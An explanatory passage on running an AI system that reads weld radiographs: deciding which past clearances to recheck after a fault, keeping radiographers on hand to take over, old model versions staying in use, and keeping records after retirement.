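Stopping the reader protects only the films it has not yet read, so the company also has to decide which earlier clearances it can still trust. If the cause was a scanner fault that began on 3 March, the company can recheck the films scanned since then. If it does not know the cause, it may have to reread every film the reader cleared.

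A site that has lost its radiographers cannot easily take over from a failed AI reader or recheck the films it has cleared. Suppose the reader fails with 4,000 films still to read. At five minutes each, they would take 333 hours, or nearly six weeks for two radiographers who each read for 30 hours a week. Rereading 5,000 films it had already cleared would take another seven weeks. The company needs to keep enough radiographers or have a contract for temporary ones. Otherwise, the cost of delay will discourage managers from switching the reader off.

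Organisations may also keep an old system long after a better one is available. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations used version 2 of Epic's sepsis model, but more than 100 still used version 1. This was four years after the Michigan study and nearly three years after Epic released version 2. With a fixed review date, the owner would have to justify keeping a system. When the company retires the weld reader, someone must take charge of its records and old versions, because the pipes it cleared will still be in use.
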